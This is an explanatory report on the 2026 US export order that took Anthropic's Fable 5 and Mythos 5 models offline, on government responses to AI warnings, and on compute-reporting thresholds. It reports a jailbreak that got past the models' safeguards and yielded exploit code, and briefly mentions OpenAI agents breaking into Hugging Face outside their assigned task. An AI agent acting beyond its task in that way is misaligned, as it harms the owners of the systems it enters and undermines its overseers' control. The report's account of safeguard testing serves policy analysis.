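On Friday morning, Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for him around noon and that he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

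Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, and the models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

### How an order about foreigners reached every customer

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, had no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

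The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, which took effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a general regulation requires. The department also skipped the consultation that precedes an ordinary licensing decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

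The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving access to a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, for example, counts as an export to Canada. Companies incorporated abroad count as foreign persons, but citizens and lawful permanent residents do not, so a green-card holder could have kept access. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these might include the researchers best placed to fix the safeguards.

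Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Even a passport check at login would have missed many users, because businesses build models into their own software and send requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig warns that the restriction would apply to those requests in internal tools, customer systems and autonomous agents. An American company with a single foreign employee could therefore have put Anthropic in breach, so the only sure way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone.

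Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this account is accurate, Lutnick intended the order to cut off Americans too.

The legal theory was weak in places. Commerce had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through the cloud is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it. The letter also applied worldwide, although the rule it relied on concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries.

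Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government than most commentators and calls its authority plausible. He separates three things that Commerce might have been controlling. The first is model weights, which fit the definition of technology but never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only staff. The second is dangerous outputs, which could also count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item such as attack software. The third is all foreign access. A ban on that is the hardest to justify, and he thinks it depends on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous outputs.

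Commerce could also argue that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model by collecting its answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The article argues that the possibility of copying a model likewise should not turn access into an export.

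Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on these arguments.

### The two accounts

| | Administration officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government had repeated notice and did not object |
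| The jailbreak | It opened up dangerous cyber abilities | It was narrow and gave nothing that other public models could not |
| The request | Officials begged the company for hours to cooperate | The company had 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| The response | Amodei dismissed the danger and refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest official account in a post on X. He wrote that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The government does not appear to have published that analysis.

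Anthropic published more detail, but only from its own tests. It reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic's 12 June statement, the first public account, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code, which made the finding sound slightly milder than it was.

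The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for paying outsiders to report flaws, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her a copy of Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the report shows ordinary defensive work and should never have led to an export control. She adds that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model less useful to defenders.

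Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so few people could check her judgement. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Willison (2026), but the company did choose her. Officials considered her a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she was right. GeekWire reports that Andrew Morris, founder of another security company, GreyNoise Intelligence, reached a similar view, saying the information Fable 5 gave was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

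Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed the safeguards at all, but Anthropic's later account accepts that they obtained something the safeguards normally block. The company says it blocked this only as a precaution. Amazon therefore seems to have been right that the safeguards had failed, though the available evidence suggests that the failure did little harm.

The two sides also seem to have been judging different dangers. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce. Officials were apparently worried about what a better jailbreak might release, since one told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A small gap in the safeguards is more worrying when the model is more dangerous. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But that doesn't rule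 one out, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find one.

There was no agreed measure for settling the argument. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

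### The terms of relief

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to a US official, they wanted to show that the company had already resolved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, judged the changes insufficient and asked for more.

The government first eased the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter from Lutnick that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if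 officials cared most about who was using the model, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users and Fable 5 was open to anyone.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's letter listed three things to which Anthropic had agreed, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, which draws on Reuters:

- to look for security risks in the models and address them proactively;
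- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to tell the government about any malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

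Anthropic's promises about future models matter more than the classifier, which deals with one technique. A dispute over two products ended with Anthropic agreeing to work with the government on releases it had not yet planned. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick announced his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the technical case for withdrawing Fable 5 was weak. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it conflicts with the US official's account that CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate.

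### Testing the explanations

The models' capability seems to have been necessary for the order, but something else triggered it. A jailbreak would probably have brought this response only for a Mythos-class model. Developers and security researchers broadly accept that every current model can be jailbroken in some way, and Washington had never before withdrawn one for that reason. But capability cannot explain the timing. Anthropic had supplied Mythos Preview to selected companies since April without an export order. Fable 5 then made a model of that class available to the public, and officials who had known about the release did not act for two days. Commerce later lifted the controls after changes to the safeguards, with no reported reduction in what the underlying model could do.

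A call from Amazon may have prompted the order. Several news organisations independently reported the call, and it closely fits the order's timing. Amazon both competes with Anthropic in selling AI models and is one of its largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. But Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

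Kessler's statement can be true even if the warning triggered the government's action. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, and White House officials said the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings. On that account, the warning led to the evaluation. Any evaluation done between Thursday's call and Friday's letter must have been quick.

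A *Washington Post* report suggests that the warning mattered less. The *Post* reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, following a dispute about which companies could use Mythos. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the *Post*. The story does make Amazon look less responsible, but his ownership doesn't make it false. If the report is right, Amazon gave officials an occasion to do something that some of them already wanted to do.

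The warning also does little to explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's models. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

Both sides agree that officials informally asked Anthropic on Friday afternoon to take the models down, and that it did not. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing them, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort". Another source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

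A few weeks earlier, officials had objected to a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos because they suspected the company of ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls, though a source close to Anthropic disputes that there was any threat. Nobody disputes that Anthropic cut off the company's access. No order followed. Across the two cases, the same officials used their formal power only when Anthropic held out.

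The comparison is far from perfect, since dropping one customer costs a company much less than withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. The sequence of events on 12 June also leaves some doubt about whether the refusal caused the order. Lutnick told Amodei during a call that day that the letter was coming, and Anthropic made at least some of its arguments to officials after learning that controls were on the way. Officials may have decided earlier in the afternoon than their talk of a last resort implies. Anthropic refused to withdraw the models within 90 minutes and without a written account of the threat, as many companies would have, but it is not clear that it refused to fix anything.

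**Bad relations** between Anthropic and the administration may have contributed to the June order. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. One administration official told Axios that colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt "they screwed us". Another source said that if the company could not make its models jailbreak-proof, the answer might be an "attitude fix". A change of attitude would not fix a technical danger, so the remark suggests that officials were judging the company's attitude as well as its model.

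Sacks and a White House official both denied any link between the shutdown and the Pentagon dispute. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic that spring, and Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, had helped. A government set on punishing the company would have had little reason to let Fable 5 launch or to lift the controls within three weeks.

Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but never issued an order. OpenAI complied, but it was also on better terms with the administration, so the contrast with Anthropic could be explained by either Anthropic's refusal or its bad relations with officials. Telling these apart would require a case where a developer that officials liked refused a request, or one they disliked complied at once. The telecommunications episode is closest to the second, and it supports the refusal explanation, but it is a single case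 with a much smaller demand.

Suspicion of China may also have contributed. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This would explain why Commerce cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic says officials never raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, and there is no public evidence of who gained access or how.

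The government holds some of the missing evidence. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether officials gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They wanted answers by 26 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published any. The question about other models is the most useful for identifying what triggered the intervention, because an answer would show whether officials knew that a comparable model had the same weakness and left it on the market.

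## Whose warnings do governments act on?

The fastest known response to a warning came in June 2026, when Amazon privately told a senior official about a specific flaw in Fable 5 and the Commerce Department forced the model offline about a day later. Public warnings about the general dangers of AI from researchers, employees and the heads of the laboratories have led to bills, letters and voluntary promises, but no government is known to have ordered a developer to do anything in response.

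*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out. He wanted mandatory third-party testing and a government power to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models*. Two days later, officials used export controls to block Anthropic's models, without the independent testing he had proposed. Any comparison with Amazon's report is rough and a little unfair to the essay, because Amodei was asking for a law that only Congress could pass, while Amazon had reported a fault in a product that Commerce believed it could already restrict.

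### Accusations that Chinese developers copied American models

American developers have accused Chinese rivals of distillation, which means training models on answers collected from American models. Distillation costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it breaks the American companies' terms of use.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Trump's adviser David Sacks supported the claim on television within days. That April, the House select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave much more detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Two months later, in a memo to agencies, the White House science adviser,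 Michael Kratsios, accused entities, mainly Chinese ones, of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share information with American developers.

Washington accepted the accusation and offered to help the companies that made it, but it does not appear to have publicly penalised any Chinese developer over it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei was still asking for measures against unauthorised distillation in September. In late November, Congress was negotiating over three export bills that he supports, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. These bills cover advanced American technology such as Nvidia's chips and would not stop anyone from collecting a model's answers.

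The accusations named companies, gave numbers and reached an administration inclined to believe them, yet the government was slow to respond, which suggests that specific evidence is not enough. Officials had no obvious order to issue, because the American developers could close the accounts themselves and the Chinese companies were mostly beyond the reach of American regulators. The American developers also held most of the evidence, in their account records. Kratsios's memo was plausibly a response to what they reported, although he presented it as based on the government's own information.

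### Employees and former employees

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from reporting problems to federal authorities. Several senators wrote to OpenAI that summer to ask how it treated staff. The commission does not appear to have announced any enforcement action.

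The complaint alleged a specific breach of law and went to an agency with jurisdiction, but the only visible result was informal requests from senators. OpenAI had already released most former employees from its non-disparagement terms in May 2024, after press reports about the terms, so neither the letter nor the complaint could have caused that change.

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In the extract quoted by Reece (2026), they argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. No government is known to have acted on the letter. It may have had more influence on the signatories' employers. Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title, and Sam Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, though neither fact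 proves that the letter started the discussion.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. In posts on X, he accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that he wanted a pause in development to keep superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly supported the warning the next day and put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%.

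Several official acts came soon after, but Coxon seems to have had less to do with them than their timing suggests. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that his post drew 165 million views and that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level AI agency within days. But Malone News dates Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to 3 and 4 September, before Coxon resigned. If both outlets mean the same bill, he cannot have prompted it, and if there were two, Sanders was already working on AI legislation.

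California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI bills the day after Coxon's post, according to the newsletter AI Central. But the state's legislature must finish passing bills by the end of August in even-numbered years, so lawmakers had approved both before Coxon resigned. His post could have affected only whether or when Newsom signed them.

Senators were also drafting a bill that week that would make frontier developers legally responsible for designing their products to minimise catastrophic risks. AI Central traces all of the week's activity to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That seems too simple, because the newsletter also reports that the bill's sponsors cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had assisted weapons research. With so many possible causes in the same few days, it isn't possible to tell whether Coxon influenced the bill.

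Employees kept raising concerns inside the companies. Axios reported in late November that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). There had been no official response by the start of December, but this means little because only a few days had passed.

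### Researchers outside the companies

Independent researchers have been warning for longer. In March 2023, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. They asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No government imposed one. Italy restricted ChatGPT within days, but its regulator cited data protection failures, including a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letter prompted the restriction.

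Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, briefed Congress in September 2026. He has as much authority as anyone on the technical questions, and he left Google in 2023, so he no longer works for a company that would benefit from the rules. Even so, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement by early December. Coxon's resignation, the essays by laboratory leaders and the news about hacking agents came at about the same time as his briefing, so if Congress passes a law, it will be hard to tell how much Hinton contributed.

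Expertise did not carry much weight in June either, when officials dismissed Katie Moussouris, who opposed the controls on Fable 5, as a partisan.

### What the laboratories asked for in September

The laboratories themselves have called for oversight for several years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In November 2024, Anthropic's Amodei told a government safety summit that testing should be mandatory because nothing verified that companies were following their own safety plans (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models*, 2024).

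On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what agents might do outside their assigned task. He feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express reported that his plan had three steps.

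1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping restrictions on advanced chips.

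Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman followed. Governments were much less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump also called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came seventeen days after the essay. Like Amodei's plan, it uses outside auditors, but it lets the companies set their own pace. The essay and the run of incidents that summer may both have helped bring about the accord. The administration, which rejected regulation, also had its own reasons to prefer a voluntary promise.

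### Two different requests on 30 November

Amodei and Altman asked for different things when they returned to the subject on 30 November, but many press accounts treated their statements as a joint appeal for regulation.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) makes the more concrete proposals. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five elements of a law that would apply only to frontier companies: risk assessments when training or internal use begins, mandatory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one, and a ban on training or deploying models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The essay gives no figures for the capability thresholds, which a qualified agency would set.

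In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold. They did not ask for mandatory government testing or a power to block models, and they did not say who would enforce the limits. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September, but the November statement on its own gave officials no particular action to take.

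OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each successive piece of a text, then takes the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. The measure is precise, but companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and allow for the different ways their models divide it up. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as hack into a bank.

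Reports of Amodei's essay mention three different delays, which are easy to confuse. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) separates them clearly.

| Length | Who it binds | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | All frontier developers, if Congress passes a law | Use of a much more capable model to improve the next generation |
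| 14 days after training ends | Anthropic, as a trial | Research use of a new leading model to improve the next generation |
| At least six weeks | Anthropic, for one model | The start of pretraining, moved from November to January 2027 |

During the first two delays, a developer could still use the new model for safety work. The third delay concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, although The Business Times also describes it as a delayed release. Amodei rejected a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

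Some lawmakers thought he had asked for too little. Casar responded that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Business Times attributes the better prospects for legislation to the Democrats' midterm victories and growing public concern. If a law passes in 2027, the laboratories will probably have had more influence on what it contains than on whether it passed.

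### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or regulators meant to restrain it. Sacks alleged it the day after the September essay, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend competition law to form a cartel, and of seeking an approval process that would replace liability for harmful products. Amodei had named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. Sacks disputed its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

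The economic argument is that audits cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a large company can afford them and a startup may not. Malone News compares this with the Chicago meatpackers, who supported federal inspection in 1906 and got taxpayers to pay for it. The meat really was dirty, so the comparison shows that a company can be right about a danger and still profit from the rules that address it.

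The suspicion grew because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. ABC News cites analysts and former government evaluators who thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the rules for their own oversight.

In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further than federal law. By then, Anthropic had already sold its shares, and it and OpenAI had each delayed some work, as Sacks had told them to. Both companies argue that a law is needed because one company's restraint does little if others carry on. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and OpenAI complained that it was making costly safety decisions without knowing whether rivals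 were doing the same.

Sacks repeated the charge after that essay, saying the costs would fall on businesses that build small custom models. That objection is weak against a law limited to frontier companies, though a later Congress or agency could widen the law. AI Central points out that developers of open models may have no central organisation in which to place an evaluator. This is true of a loose group of volunteers, but Meta has a central organisation where an evaluator could work.

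The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Required audits and embedded evaluators could well favour large companies, particularly if the evaluators share funders with the companies they check. A 60- to 90-day wait would probably hurt the leading laboratory most, because rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei also wanted mandatory tests in 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller, which is some evidence against the charge.

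Other critics accept the need for rules but object to the people proposing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Officials seem more willing to overlook a company's interests when it warns about something they already want to restrict. They took Amazon's report seriously even though Amazon was both a rival of Anthropic and an investor in it, so self-interest doesn't explain why they ignored one warning and acted on another.

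### Whistleblower laws and expert alerts

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, protects some employees who warn the authorities. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. The same protection covers reports that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

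The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a researcher who only trains models. AI Central describes Coxon as a pretraining researcher. He also warned the public on X, which is not one of the channels the act protects.

In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act. The panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter duties on models with systemic risk. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then investigate under Articles 91 and 92, but it does not have to.

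Neither channel is publicly known to have led to action against a developer. The California act and the Commission's enforcement powers date only from 2026, and confidentiality hides any use of the channels. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports every year, which should at least show whether anyone has used the law.

### Does a private technical finding work faster?

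The Fable 5 case fits the hypothesis that governments act faster on a specific technical finding brought privately to a senior official than on a public warning about general risk. It doesn't show which factor mattered, because Amazon's report was private and specific but also came from a large company, concerned a product already on sale, and reached officials who had a legal tool available. Some of those officials may have wanted to restrict the model before Amazon called, in which case the single day between warning and order overstates how quickly a finding alone can lead to action.

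It is unclear whether Mythos Preview is a second example. Anthropic briefed officials privately before they warned the banks, but the officials met with the banks on the day of the public announcement, so either the briefing or the announcement could have prompted the meeting.

Specific findings can get officials' attention without being delivered privately. In September, the senators drafting a bill cited a disclosure Anthropic had published that week. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy in the coming decades. Experts said the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, according to VandeHei and Allen. This finding is specific, technical and public, so an official response in the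 next few weeks would suggest that a private conversation isn't necessary.

The public record is also biased towards the hypothesis. Amazon's call became known because a dramatic order followed it, while a private warning that officials ignore may never reach the press. A fair test would include the ignored warnings, but no government publishes a list of them.

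## What happens when computing power or access grows without the government's knowledge or consent?

No government is publicly known to have acted against a frontier developer for hiding how much computing power it used to train a model. The closest cases involve who may use a finished model, how a data centre gets its electricity, and where restricted chips end up. In each, officials knew about the growth well before they acted, so secrecy explains little of what they did.

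### Why laws count computing operations

Officials learn most of what they know about new models from the companies that build them. A compute threshold requires companies to disclose some of this information. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they can estimate the total before there is a model to test. EU legislators cited this "upfront allocation of compute resources" when they explained their notification rule (*Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

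| Law | Threshold | What follows for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, and duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and safety tests | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
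| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations or more | A licence to export the weights of a closed model | Issued January 2025, never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties, heavier for large developers | In force since January 2026 |

In the EU, the two-week notice period starts when a model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that the model will pass it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the developer sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that if the Commission rejects a developer's arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold rather than from the date of the rejection.

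The American threshold was ten times higher. Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) requiring developers to report every quarter. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that the rule would also cover large computing clusters and plans for the following six months.

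The proposal's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, so Commerce justified it largely by the needs of the defence industry. Commerce wanted to know whether military suppliers could get reliable models, and whether adversaries might use such models to develop weapons. The proposal never became law. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, still listed it as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day in office, and the federal government does not appear to have replaced the proposal with any general duty to report large training runs.

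The AI Diffusion Rule went further than reporting. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), developers would have needed permission to send a closed model's weights abroad, and officials would have refused it by default for most countries.

California's act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. This threshold determines which developers the act covers, but the act does not require them to tell the state when a model passes it.

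### How quickly a training run passes the thresholds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they achieve 40% of that peak. The cluster then performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At this speed, the run passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold after 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, and the 10^26 FLOP threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

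A developer that reserves 100,000 chips for a month knows before training starts that its model will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its two weeks to give notice begin during planning. If the two weeks began only when the run crossed the threshold, the run would have used about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold, by the time notice was due.

The proposed American rule would also have applied to this project, but because of the cluster's computing capacity. It covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of these 100,000 chips. The Commerce Department could have learned of the cluster before any run began, regardless of what the owner planned to do with it.

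### What an outsider could observe

A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide. If each chip draws about 700 watts, as Nvidia's H100 does, the chips alone need 70 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling could bring the total to around 140 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. The local utility would know about it, satellite photographs would show the building and its cooling equipment, and chip makers and customs authorities would have records of the hardware. Malaysia plans to collect some of this evidence directly. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

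This evidence doesn't show what the chips are doing. Over a year, the cluster in the example could complete twelve training runs of 10^26 FLOP or spend the whole time answering users' questions, and the electricity bills might look much the same. A developer could also split a run between several sites or rent capacity from a cloud company, so no single building would show the run's full size. Outside evidence therefore gives a rough upper limit on training compute. To establish the actual figure, an authority needs records from the developer or cloud company.

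The 2023 American order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their foreign customers' identities and record those customers' payments and internet addresses. Such records could show who rented the machines, but not necessarily what model the customers built with them.

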